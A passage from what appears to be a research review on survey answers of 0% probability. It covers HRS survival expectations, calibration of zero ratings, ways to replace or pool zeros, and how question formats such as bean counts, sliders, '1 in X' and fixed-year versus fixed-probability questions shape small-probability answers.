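Later deaths provide a more independent check. Hudomiet and Willis used each model to predict people's chances of surviving another eight years, then compared the predictions with who was still alive in 2010. Both models predicted survival well up to about age 84 but overestimated it at older ages. For a 90-year-old, the actual chance was about 20%. The mean model predicted 55% and the modal model 45%, which is still more than double the actual chance.

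The modal model also came closer to the actual effects of factors that influence survival. Among otherwise similar people, those who exercised regularly had a chance of surviving from 75 to 95 that was 12.8 percentage points higher. People's answers implied a difference of 3.5 points under the modal model and 1.9 under the mean model.

These results are better evidence about answers of 50% than about zeros. Hudomiet and Willis attribute the improvement to how their model treats answers of 50%, which it allows to stand for much lower chances. Its treatment of zeros has the opposite effect, because reading a very old person's 0% as an underlying belief of 10% or 20% raises the predicted survival rate, which was already too high at those ages.

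There is also some evidence against the hypothesis's assumption that people report the mode. Reporting the mode often amounts to reporting the proportion of cases one knows about, and simple counting poorly described how Zhu and colleagues' participants judged the weather. People might still count this way when asked about their own future, where they have much less experience to draw on.

The most useful way to separate this hypothesis from rounding is to ask for a range. People who round should give a narrow range close to zero, while people with vague beliefs should give one that extends much higher. In the dementia questions, the 15.5% of zeros that respondents changed to ranges fit the modal account fairly well, and the 8.3% they changed to single numbers fit rounding better. The large group who called their zeros exact doesn't fit either account easily, unless many of them meant "exact"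 loosely. Someone reporting the peak of a vague belief might call her zero exact because she had picked a definite value and hadn't rounded it.

### Events that people dismiss, overlook or avoid

A person may also say 0% because she doesn't think the event is worth considering. This resembles rounding, except that how small a probability she ignores depends on the stakes. She might say there is no chance of a fire in her house this year and still pay for fire insurance. If this explains her zero, she should give a positive number when the question concerns a decision with serious consequences, even though she has learned nothing new about fires. Researchers can't use the HRS questions to distinguish this kind of zero from a rounded one, because the questions don't vary the stakes.

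Other people may answer zero because they haven't thought of the ways the event could happen. A man asked about losing his job might consider only whether his manager is happy with him, and forget that the company could close or move abroad. Recalling only a few past cases, none of which included the event, would have a similar effect. An interviewer could check by listing several ways the man might lose his job and then asking again. His answer should rise if he had overlooked them, but stay at 0% if he had already considered and rejected them. A rise could look like a response to new evidence, even though the list contains nothing he didn't already know.

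People often answer zero even when the event is pleasant. In the 1998 HRS, 75% of people gave a 0% chance of receiving an inheritance and 74% gave a 0% chance of receiving financial help. Zeros are less common for entering a nursing home, at 56% of respondents. Fear may still add to the number of zeros, and denial is a natural suspicion when healthy people say they have no chance of dementia. Researchers could detect denial by asking each person about someone else of the same age and health. A woman in denial should give that person a positive chance and herself none.

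Protest against the question is probably a minor cause of zeros. In the German survey, 3.6% of households said they had rounded because they would have preferred not to answer. HRS respondents can also decline a question, and about 5% of responses in 1998 were refusals. On the question about double-digit inflation, refusals (14%) outnumbered zeros (10%).

### Low effort and poor numeracy

Saying "zero" is quick, and it doesn't require much understanding of percentages. In Dovern and Glas's results, 6.6% of households said they had rounded to save time and 3.7% said they weren't familiar with the concept of probability. The true shares may be higher, since some people won't admit to either.

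The HRS results are consistent with this explanation. Lillard and Willis found that the share of non-focal answers rose from about 15% among people with an elementary school education to about 40% among college graduates. The share fell with age, from about 45% at 51 to under 5% among people over 100. People who gave more non-focal answers also accumulated wealth faster. Adjusted for education, predicted net worth growth was 6.4% a year for households one standard deviation above average on this measure and 3.3% for those one standard deviation below.

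Lillard and Willis take these patterns as signs that people who give focal answers have vaguer beliefs. Poor numeracy would produce much the same patterns, because it makes both percentages and investments harder to deal with. Their measure also combines 0, 50 and 100, so it can't show whether zeros in particular are associated with slower growth in wealth.

Careless answering can't explain most zeros, however. If people said 0% just to get through the interview, they would say it about equally often whatever the question, but the share who say it ranges from 5% (for living to age 75) to 77% (for working in the future). Lillard and Willis also predicted people's answers from their age, sex, race and education, and found that the average focal answer rose with the prediction, much as the average non-focal answer did. Zeros therefore contain information about which events people think unlikely,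 even if some people give them without much thought. To identify those people, interviewers could ask about an event and its opposite at different points in the interview. Someone who answers 0% for both living to 75 and dying before 75 can't mean both answers literally.

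## How often do events rated at zero happen, and what should replace a zero?

Counting how often events rated at 0% happen tests those ratings without relying on how people explain them. None of the events should happen if people give 0% only to impossible events, and about one in a hundred should happen if people use 0% as shorthand for 1%. In the two settings where researchers have counted most directly, general-knowledge tests and survival to old age, the rate is far higher than 1%.

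### Certainty about facts

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions in four formats. In the first, participants supplied an answer and gave the probability that it was right. In the second, they gave the probability that a single statement was true, such as that absinthe is a precious stone. In the third, they picked the more likely of two answers and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. In the fourth, they were also shown two answers, but gave the probability that one of them was right, from 0% to 100%.

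People rarely give a 0% chance to an answer they supplied themselves, so the zeros come from the single statements and the full-range pairs. Roughly 20% to 30% of the answers that participants rated at 0% were correct. Ratings of 100% were about as unreliable, since roughly 17% to 28% of those answers were wrong, depending on the format.

A percentage scale stops at 0 and 100, so Fischhoff and colleagues also asked for odds, which have no upper limit. Participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right.

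| Stated odds of being right | Error rate those odds imply | Actual error rate | Odds the record justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% | 9 to 1 |

Participants made fewer errors when they stated higher odds, so the stated odds contained some information. But from the first row to the last, the stated odds rise at least 10,000-fold, while the justified odds rise only about threefold. Participants were also willing to stake money on their extreme answers, which suggests that many believed those answers.

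The exact rates depend on the questions. Confident people will make more mistakes on a test with many misleading items, where the obvious answer is wrong, than in everyday life. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an event like a house fire happens to people who rated its probability at zero.

### People who gave themselves no chance of reaching 75

The HRS has followed its first respondents long enough to check their predictions. In *Better Financial Security in Retirement?*, Abraham and Harris (2014) studied why so few Americans buy annuities that start paying only late in life. One suspected reason was that people underestimate how long they will live. They used answers from people aged 58 to 61 at the first interview, according to Conversable Economist's *life expectancy risk and annuities* (2014). The table combines the survival rates from PLANSPONSOR's *Paper Advocates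 for Wider Use of Longevity Annuities* with the figure for the most confident group from *Health and Retirement study indicates people wildly underestimate how long they will* (2014).

| Stated chance of living to 75 | Share who did |
|---|---|
| 0% | about half |
| 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | a little over 78% |

On the 0-to-10 scale used in 1992, rounding could turn a subjective probability of up to 5% into a 0. The survival rate among people who answered 0 was about 50%, ten times that maximum.

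An answer of 0 was still a moderately useful sign of poor survival prospects, although respondents expressed it as a certainty. *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?* (Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues, 2017) followed 6,758 respondents aged 54 to 65 in 1992, of whom 7.1% had answered 0 and 72.8% reached 75. The overall odds of survival were therefore about 2.7 to 1, while the zero group's odds were about even. If we can compare these figures across the two samples, people who answered 0 had a little over a third of the overall odds of survival. People who answered 100% had odds only about 30% higher than the overall odds.

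The zeros also make the group's answers much less accurate. The average Brier penalty in Bago d'Uva and colleagues' sample was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 that everyone would have received for answering 50%. If half of the people who answered 0 survived, their average penalty was 0.5. Changing only their answers, which were 7% of the total, to 50% would then lower the sample's average penalty to about 0.241, below the 0.25 benchmark.

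Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, looked at deaths in the first two years among people aged 46 to 65. Mortality fell almost steadily as the stated chance of reaching 75 rose from 10% to 100%. People who answered 0 had the second-highest death rate, after those who answered 10%. Hurd and McGarry conclude that the zeros came from a mixture of people, some at high risk and others with prospects closer to average who had misunderstood the question or given a convenient number. The gap between the 0 and 10% groups wasn't statistically significant, and there were only 183 deaths in the whole sample. But Hill and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction among people over 70.

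The survival figures give a rough idea of the mixture. Suppose some of the people who answered 0 were certain to die before 75 and the rest had the average 73% chance of reaching it. For half of everyone who answered 0 to reach 75, about 31% would have to belong to the first group. People's real chances surely varied more than this, but most of the zeros can't have come from people who were right to rule out reaching 75.

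Many of these people also stopped answering 0 within two years. Only 2.1% of Hurd and McGarry's respondents answered 0 in both 1992 and 1994. If about 7% answered 0 in 1992, as in the slightly older sample, fewer than a third of them did so again in 1994. The survey switched to a 100-point scale between those years, which probably accounts for some of the change.

### Extreme forecasts in the tournament

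Forecasters choose their numbers more carefully than survey respondents, but 19% of the GJP forecasts were still 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues' rounding tests give indirect evidence of how accurate these forecasts were. Rounding every forecast from 0% to 14% to about 7% slightly improved the median Brier score for forecasters as a whole but made the median score for superforecasters much worse. The contrast is larger under the logarithmic score, with a median improvement of 7.5% for the whole group and a median loss of 55% for superforecasters.

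Raising a forecast from 0% to 7.1% improves the average Brier score if such events happen more than 3.6% of the time, which is half of 7.1%. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had already changed each 0% to 1%, and raising that to 7.1% improves the average score if the events happen more than about 3.2% of the time. Forecasters whose 0% forecasts were wrong as often as the ones about living to 75 would improve their scores greatly by making this change.

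Friedman and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the logarithmic score to its severe penalties for near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. That explanation is reasonable, but the test doesn't isolate the zeros. Rounding to 7% also moves forecasts of 10% closer to zero, which improves the score whenever the event doesn't happen. A group that mostly answered 10% could therefore gain from rounding even if no event it rated at zero happened. The average results are also less clear, since rounding improved the mean logarithmic score for all forecasters by only 1.1% and made the mean Brier score worse.

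How much trust an extreme forecast deserved depended heavily on whether a superforecaster made it, so an analyst who shifts everyone's zeros by the same amount will improve some people's forecasts and worsen others'.

### Overconfident, or never meant literally?

People can be sincerely certain and still be wrong, so these failures show only that the zeros were too low, not that people didn't mean them.

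Suppose events rated at 0% happen 2% of the time. The people who gave those ratings may have had a well-calibrated belief of 2% and reported it carelessly, or they may have faithfully reported an overconfident belief of exactly zero. The outcomes are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as a follow-up question or a bet, to tell which is true.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely it is that people were using zero as shorthand for a small probability. Nobody rounds 25% down to 0% on a percentage scale unless they use only 0, 50 and 100, so shorthand can't explain most of the failures in the general-knowledge tests. It explains the odds experiment even less well, because participants who wrote a million to one could just as easily have written twenty to one. Even if they meant "a million to one" as a figure of speech for near-certainty, they were wrong one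 time in ten.

The modal response hypothesis probably explains part of the gap between the HRS respondents' answers of 0 and their actual survival rate, with overconfidence, misunderstanding and carelessness explaining the rest. In the model of Hudomiet and Willis, a person whose belief is almost flat across the scale can answer 0 even though her credence is close to 50%. For instance, a Beta(0.98, 1.02) distribution has a mean of 49% and a peak at 0. If everyone who gave themselves no chance of reaching 75 had a belief like that, the group would be well calibrated with half of them surviving. But Hudomiet and Willis note that zeros typically come from beliefs whose mean is also low, so we can't assume that all these respondents had nearly flat beliefs.

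### What to put in place of a zero

When an analyst can't ask people what they meant by zero, the right way to treat those answers depends on whether she wants to predict the event, describe what people believe or explain what they do.

Leaving the zeros out is the simplest option and often the worst, because people who answer zero differ from those who don't. In Bago d'Uva and colleagues' sample, 13.1% of women who hadn't finished high school answered 0, compared with 1.9% of women with a college degree. The average stated chance of reaching 75 was 59% in the first group and 74% in the second, a gap of 15.8 percentage points, very close to the actual survival gap of 16.1 points. Without the zeros, the averages would be 67% and 76%, and the gap would shrink to 8.4 points. An analyst would then wrongly conclude that women's answers reflect only about half of the actual gap.

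Replacing each zero with a small fixed number keeps these people in the data. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, 0.5% is the largest credence that rounds to 0, and 1% is the smallest positive answer available. Either number is a convention, and the choice affects the results. If an event rated at zero happens, the penalty under the logarithmic score is 4.6 if the analyst replaced the zero with 1%, 5.3 if she used 0.5%, and 11.5 if she used 0.001%.

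Replacing zeros with a fixed value can also give the worse of two forecasts the better score. Suppose one person says 0.1%, another says 0%, and the event happens. The first receives a penalty of 6.9, but the second receives only 4.6 if her zero becomes 1%. To prevent this, the analyst has to raise every forecast below 1% to 1%, which erases the difference between 0.1% and 0.9%.

Replacing a zero with an interval avoids false precision. If someone usually answers in tens, her 0 could become the interval from 0% to 5%, as in the method of Giustinelli and colleagues. This is the best way to describe what she believes if she answered zero because she was rounding. It doesn't correct for overconfidence, and the actual survival rate of the HRS zero group was 45 points above the top of that interval.

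For predicting events, the natural replacement for a zero is how often events have happened when people gave similar answers of zero. If events that people rated at 0% have happened 2% of the time, treating the next such answer as 2% gives the best expected score on any proper scoring rule. It is hard to decide which answers are similar. About half of the people who gave themselves no chance of reaching 75 reached it, but 50% would be far too high a replacement for a 0% answer about a house fire, because house fires are rare, whereas most people live to 75.

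One way round this is to carry over the effect on the odds instead of the failure rate, so that the replacement depends on how common the event is. Among the HRS respondents, the odds of an event after an answer of 0 were about 0.37 times its overall odds. In a two-choice quiz where half the statements are true, a failure rate of 25% for zeros corresponds to a similar factor, 0.33. Applied to an event that normally happens 5% of the time, a factor of 0.37 gives just under 2%. The factor may not stay the same for rare events, and it should be much smaller for superforecasters.

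It also takes many past outcomes to support a very low probability. If none of *n* independent events rated at zero has happened, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is about 3/*n*. With fifty events, that limit is nearly 6%. Even if someone had answered 0% to all 380 GJP questions and been right every time, the limit would be about 0.8%. Lowering it to 0.001% would take about 300,000 independent events, none of which happened.

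Any of these replacements can mislead an analyst who is trying to explain behaviour. Bago d'Uva and colleagues use a simple model in which a person can pay C to insure against a loss L that she suffers if she lives past a certain age. She buys the insurance if she thinks the chance of living that long is at least C/L. Suppose the insurance costs 20 and the loss is 100. Someone who believes her chance is zero won't buy at any price, and if her actual chance is 50%, she faces an expected loss of 50 when she could have paid 20. An analyst who replaces her 0% with the observed 50% will predict that she buys. According to PLANSPONSOR, Abraham and Harris suspect that this kind of pessimism is one reason for the weak demand for annuities, and correcting the answers would hide it.

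### Pooling several forecasts

The choice of replacement matters most when an analyst combines forecasts by multiplication. Suppose five people give an event chances of 0%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The plain average is 9%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. This is the same as averaging the log-odds.

The geometric method has the advantage that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter if all five people later learn of evidence with the same likelihood ratio. With the plain average, a likelihood ratio of 8 gives 44% if the analyst updates the 9% average, but 38% if each person updates first and the analyst then averages the results.

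The price is extreme sensitivity to zeros:

| Treatment of the 0% forecast | Geometric mean of odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Literal zero | 0% | 9.0% |
| 0.001% | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| Left out | 10.1% | 11.3% |

A literal zero makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other four people answered, and would do the same with four thousand others. If another person had answered 100%, the calculation would involve zero times infinity and have no answer. If the analyst replaces the zero with a small positive probability, that person's influence depends on the size of the group. Making the replacement ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by about 1.6 in a group of five, but lowers them by only 2% in a group of a hundred. If twenty of the hundred answered 0, making all their replacements ten times smaller again divides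 the pooled odds by about 1.6.

The plain average is almost the same whether one person answers 0% or 1%. The median is 10% in every row of the table, so it is a sensible option if you have no idea what the zero meant. The difference between those answers might be real, though, and both methods give it little or no weight. If the person who said 0% knew that the organisers had cancelled the event, the combined estimate should be 0%, which is what the geometric mean gives.

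It is possible to be wary of individual zeros and still make extreme pooled forecasts, as GJP's tournament-winning method shows. According to Friedman and colleagues, the team weighted people's forecasts by their past performance, combined them and then "extremized" the result, which means moving it towards 0% or 100%. One way to do this is to multiply the log-odds by a constant greater than 1. With a constant of 1.5, the 9% average becomes 3%. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the evidence and stays cautious because of what she doesn't know, so the group as a whole can justify more confidence than its typical member, without any one person's zero determining the forecast.

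### Keeping people away from the ends

Organisers can also prevent the problem by not accepting 0% or 100%. The official US intelligence scale, for example, runs only from 1% to 99%. It has no term for a zero chance, so Friedman and colleagues had to put the GJP zeros in the lowest category.

A lower limit of 1% on forecasts caps the logarithmic penalty for a failed forecast at 4.6 and worsens the score only slightly when the true chance is lower. If an event has a chance of 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who has to say 1% loses about 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic score. But the forecast overstates the risk a hundredfold, which is more serious for anyone who acts on it. A limit of 0.1% would reduce the overstatement to tenfold and raise the largest penalty to 6.9.

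Limits on the allowed answers don't help if the scoring rule rewards extreme answers, as the plain distance between forecast and outcome does. The forecasting platform Metaculus describes an equivalent rule in its *Scores FAQ*, where the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. If a platform used such a rule and banned answers below 1%, everyone with a credence under 50% would get the best expected score by answering 1%, so an answer of 1% would be as hard to interpret as the zeros it replaced.

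## Which question formats let people express small probabilities?

Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening can report this only if the form allows an answer that small. On many forms, the nearest choices are 0 and a number far above 1 in 1,000, so some people answer 0 even though they think the event is possible. The table's figures for printed lines assume that the line, or its magnified part, is 10 centimetres long and that the researcher reads marks to the nearest millimetre.

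| Format | Smallest positive answer | How to answer zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ten beans, or a scale from 0 to 10 | 10% | Empty plate, or 0 |
| Twenty beans | 5% | Empty plate |
| Whole percentages, typed or on a slider | 1% | 0 |
| Printed line from 0% to 100% | 1% | Mark at the end |
| Percentages with one decimal | 0.1% | 0 |
| Printed line with 0–1% magnified | 0.01% | Mark at the end |
| Odds | No limit | 0 to 1 |
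| "1 in X" | No limit | Not possible |
| Logarithmic scale | No limit | Not possible |
| Comparison with known events | Set by the rarest event offered | Not possible; the lowest answer is "less likely than the rarest" |

With the last three formats, a person can't answer zero unless the researcher adds a separate option for it. A lack of zeros in such data is therefore not evidence that everyone considers the event possible.

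### Defining zero on a coarse scale

In the Indian bean task in *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, an empty plate meant being sure that the event wouldn't happen, and one or two beans meant that it was unlikely "but it is still possible". The researchers chose ten beans to keep the task easy, knowing that people would have to round to the nearest 10%. A chance below 5% would therefore round to an empty plate, even though the person thought the event was possible.

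Suppose a man thinks he has a 3% chance of dying within a year. If he rounds to the nearest bean, he leaves the plate empty, which under the instructions means he is sure to survive. If he follows the instructions, he puts down one bean because he isn't sure, and so reports more than three times the risk he believes in. Either choice is reasonable, and an analyst can't tell from the plate which rule he followed.

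The wording of the question also affected the answers. Interviewers asked a random half of the respondents about dying and the other half about being alive. When the researchers converted all the answers to chances of survival, the average for surviving ten years was 11 points higher among those asked about being alive, a difference of about one bean, the smallest step on the scale.

Reserving 0% for certainty can create a similar difficulty on a finer scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey in which 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults made forecasts about AI systems having subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel. The researchers' median probability for systems existing at the time was 1%, the smallest positive whole percentage. A respondent who takes 0% to mean certainty may answer 1% even if she puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, giving the same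 answer as someone whose estimate is a hundred times higher.

Labelling the bottom of the scale "almost impossible" would avoid the clash, but the analyst would no longer learn who is certain.

### Typing a number or pointing to it

Researchers can get fewer answers of zero without offering smaller answer options. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned a nationally representative Dutch sample to three formats for judging the chances of health events, such as dying or getting the flu. One group answered an open-ended question with their own numbers, another used a visual line from 0% to 100%, and a third used the same line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. Both visual scales produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than the open-ended question did, especially among people with low numeracy.

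The plain line also reduced the zeros, so a shortage of small numbers can't have been their only cause. People asked for a number have to think of one, and 0, 50 and 100 come to mind easily, while people pointing at a line only have to choose a position. But someone who aims for the end of the line and misses slightly records 1% or 2%, so some people who didn't record a zero may have meant to.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman also compared the answers with people's health behaviour and outcomes. Answers in all three formats correlated significantly with these, and where the formats differed, the visual scales seemed slightly more valid. This is modest evidence that the visual scales produced better answers, not just less bunched ones. However, a correlation shows whether people who give higher numbers face higher risks, and it can be strong even if events that people rate at 1% happen far more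 or less often than that. Respondents preferred the plain line to the magnifier, whatever their numeracy.

People tended to overrate improbable health risks, so earlier researchers developed a scale that magnifies the section from 0% to 1%. In *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) judged the scale by whether it lowered answers about events that belong in the magnified section without lowering answers about more likely events. This criterion is sensible because a scale that lowers every answer may only be drawing people's attention to small numbers.

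Sliders also raise the problem of where to start the handle. Maffioli and Mohanan (2018), in *Touching beliefs*, randomly assigned 150 people to answer with a touchscreen slider and 150 to answer with twenty beans in a trial in rural Uttar Pradesh. The slider started at 0%, but people had to touch it before going on, so nobody could answer zero by doing nothing. The slider group gave slightly fewer focal answers and found the task easier, rating its difficulty at 2.27 out of 10, compared with 3.37 in the bean group. The two groups' answers were otherwise very similar.

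We can't learn much about small probabilities from the trial, though. Maffioli and Mohanan chose the sample size to check whether the two formats' averages were within seven percentage points of each other, but an empty plate and one bean out of twenty differ by only five points.

Beans and balls also make it easier to give consistent answers when a question has several possible outcomes. *Eliciting subjective probabilities in internet surveys* reports an experiment in which some HRS respondents distributed 20 balls over seven ranges for their future Social Security benefits, and others gave percent chances. About 20% of the percent-chance answers were unusable because they were inconsistent, but nearly everyone who used the balls gave usable answers. However, each ball was worth 5%, so people could not report a smaller probability other than zero, and they could add a ball to an unlikely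 range only by taking it from another. Participants in the theft experiments faced a similar constraint, because their probabilities for the suspects had to add up to 100.

Finer scales don't necessarily give more repeatable answers. In the two studies in *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments*, seven-point rating scales were just as reliable as a probability scale from 0 to 100. Participants in *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (1993) also gave reliable answers with all three methods they used. But answers can be perfectly reliable without distinguishing between small probabilities, as when someone always gives the lowest of seven ratings to both a 1-in-100 event and a 1-in-a-million event.

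Even experts can find a continuous line hard to use. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, medical specialists disliked a line marked only at 0, 0.5 and 1 because it gave them little guidance. They put several probabilities on each line, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. Frequencies were also hard to use, because the specialists were judging cancer of the oesophagus, which is rare in the Netherlands, and they found it almost impossible to picture a hundred patients with the required characteristics. Many of the lotteries were equally hard to imagine, and comparing lotteries took far too long for the thousands of probabilities the researchers needed.

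### From percentages to "1 in X"

The public's answers about human extinction changed enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the question format. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an FRI tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated long-term threats to humanity for four months without moving each other's views much. In a separate survey, 912 college graduates answered similar questions in percentages. Their median probabilities were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

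In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. To move from 5% to 1 in 15 million by Bayes' rule, someone would need evidence about 790,000 times more probable if humanity survives than if it doesn't.

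FRI changed both the notation and the examples, so the results don't show which made the difference. The examples may have influenced what size of number people gave, since the median respondent placed extinction just below the example of a baby becoming president. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others "1 in X" with examples of more likely events, such as a die landing on five.

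The "1 in X" notation alone could lower answers somewhat. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", so someone who wants to convey the same slight worry in both formats would give a smaller probability as "1 in X". But this effect could hardly produce a 750,000-fold difference.

It seems more likely that many people had a thought like "possible but very unlikely" and converted it to a low number on whichever scale they were given. In that case, neither median is a good measure of what they believe. The second format allowed smaller answers, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

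The effect might be weaker among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and among specialists who had already formed careful views. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and the specialists gave 6%. If the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' figure only a thousandfold, it would still become 1 in 100,000. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, said of such figures that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

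Some tournament participants also answered exactly zero. Zeros made up 3% to 6% of extinction forecasts, depending on the threat, and most came from superforecasters. Other participants entered tiny positive numbers, so allowing small probabilities wasn't enough to prevent zeros.

Researchers can check whether smaller answers are more accurate only for events whose frequency they know. *The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability* describes an experiment on people's chances of being caught travelling without a ticket. A two-step frequency format reduced the usual overestimation of rare risks, so the smaller answers were more accurate in this case. But people also judge rare events better when a frequency format provides base rates, the general frequencies of such events. Base rates give away part of the answer, so improvements from a format that includes them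 can't be attributed entirely to the notation.

### Logarithmic scales and familiar events

On a logarithmic scale, small probabilities get as much space as large ones. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a simple version, defined as

IS = −log₁₀(p)

Certainty is 0 on this scale, and each increase of 1 means a tenfold drop in probability, so 1% is 2 and 0.1% is 3. Rolling a seven with two dice is 0.8, having a birthday tomorrow is 2.6, drawing a royal flush in five cards is 5.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot is 8.1. Anywhere on the scale, an error of half a unit changes the probability by a factor of about three.

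The scale is intended for explaining risks to the public, and people would need some teaching before they could answer with it. It also works poorly for likely events, because everything from 50% to 100% falls between 0.3 and 0. A log-odds scale would give equal room to very small and very large probabilities.

Comparisons with familiar events need less arithmetic. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) wrote that FRI planned to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning. If someone thinks an event is less likely than a stranger's birthday being tomorrow but more likely than being dealt a royal flush, their probability is between 1 in 365 and about 1 in 650,000. Further comparisons would narrow the range. In a comment on the post, Stan Pinsent suggested a similar method that doesn't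 use familiar events. People would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

Researchers have to define the comparison events carefully. On the Improbability Scale, being struck by lightning in a given year is rated 5.4, or about 1 in 250,000. At that rate, the chance of being struck over an 80-year life is about 1 in 3,100. If a respondent thinks of her whole life and the analyst thinks of one year, the analyst will misread her answer by a factor of 80.

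Morris also says that people usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as 0, but give these events too much weight when asked to think about them. The question can therefore change the belief it is supposed to measure, whatever scale it uses. FRI planned to test whether leading forecasters could judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answers.

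Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should treat a forecast of 0.000001% for a catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. Pinsent objected that people rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they are probably more likely to report such a belief as 0.001% than to make the opposite mistake. If he is right, raising the lowest forecasts would further exaggerate risks that people already tend to overstate.

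Judgements of known frequencies give some idea of how finely people can divide this part of the scale. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyses eleven datasets on how common people think various causes of death are, with 41 causes whose frequencies span five orders of magnitude. It fits the model

judgement = c × p^b × (1 + σξ)

where p is the true frequency, c allows for judgements that are too high or too low overall, b allows people to compress the range, and ξ is random error. The size of the error, σ, was between 0.79 and 1.97, depending on the dataset. Even after the correction for compression, then, a typical error was about 80% to 200% of the value the model predicted.

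With errors that large, people could often tell a 1-in-1,000 cause of death from a 1-in-100,000 one, but seldom from a 1-in-2,000 one. An extra decimal place would not help them, but choosing an order of magnitude would suit them fairly well. The analysis treats these errors as the most we should expect when people judge their own beliefs, since recalling how often people die of various causes is harder. That is plausible, but the data combine many people's judgements, and any one person would probably make larger errors.

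### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

To ask when something will happen, researchers can fix the year and ask for the probability, or fix the probability and ask for the year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used both formats. A random half gave the probability of reaching each milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

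For one milestone, machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the estimated chance reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-year format but after only 17 in the fixed-probability format. Earlier surveys had found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

The formats also differ in how they handle small probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a milestone within ten years. If the question fixes the period at ten years and she answers in whole percentages, she has to say 0% or 1%. If it asks when the chance will reach 10%, she can say "in 200 years". Assuming the chance is the same each year, this implies about 0.5% within ten years. The fixed-probability format can therefore capture a belief that would otherwise be reported as 0%, but the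 exact figure depends on the curve the analyst fits. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers.

In the fixed-probability format, the answer "never" corresponds to 0%. To fit a curve to that answer, an analyst has to replace it with some number of years, which is as much a convention as replacing 0% with 0.5%. "Never" is also as ambiguous as 0%, because someone who says it may mean only that she can't imagine the event happening in the next few centuries.

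Some zeros in the survey were not probabilities. Respondents also estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of an input, such as funding. Far more of them than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

The later survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used both formats too, but respondents couldn't choose "never" in the fixed-probability format. The table gives the median answers on when AI systems will have subjective experience.

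| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never happen | 10% | 25% |

The public's median estimate of the chance that AI systems will have subjective experience was 60% by 2100 in one format, but 90% by 2075 in the other. The lack of a "never" option probably explains part of this difference. If someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, their probability can't exceed 75% by any date, so they have no correct answer when asked for the year it reaches 90%. They have to name a year anyway, which makes their forecast look more confident than they are. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person's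 answers, the median forecasts no longer differed significantly between the formats.

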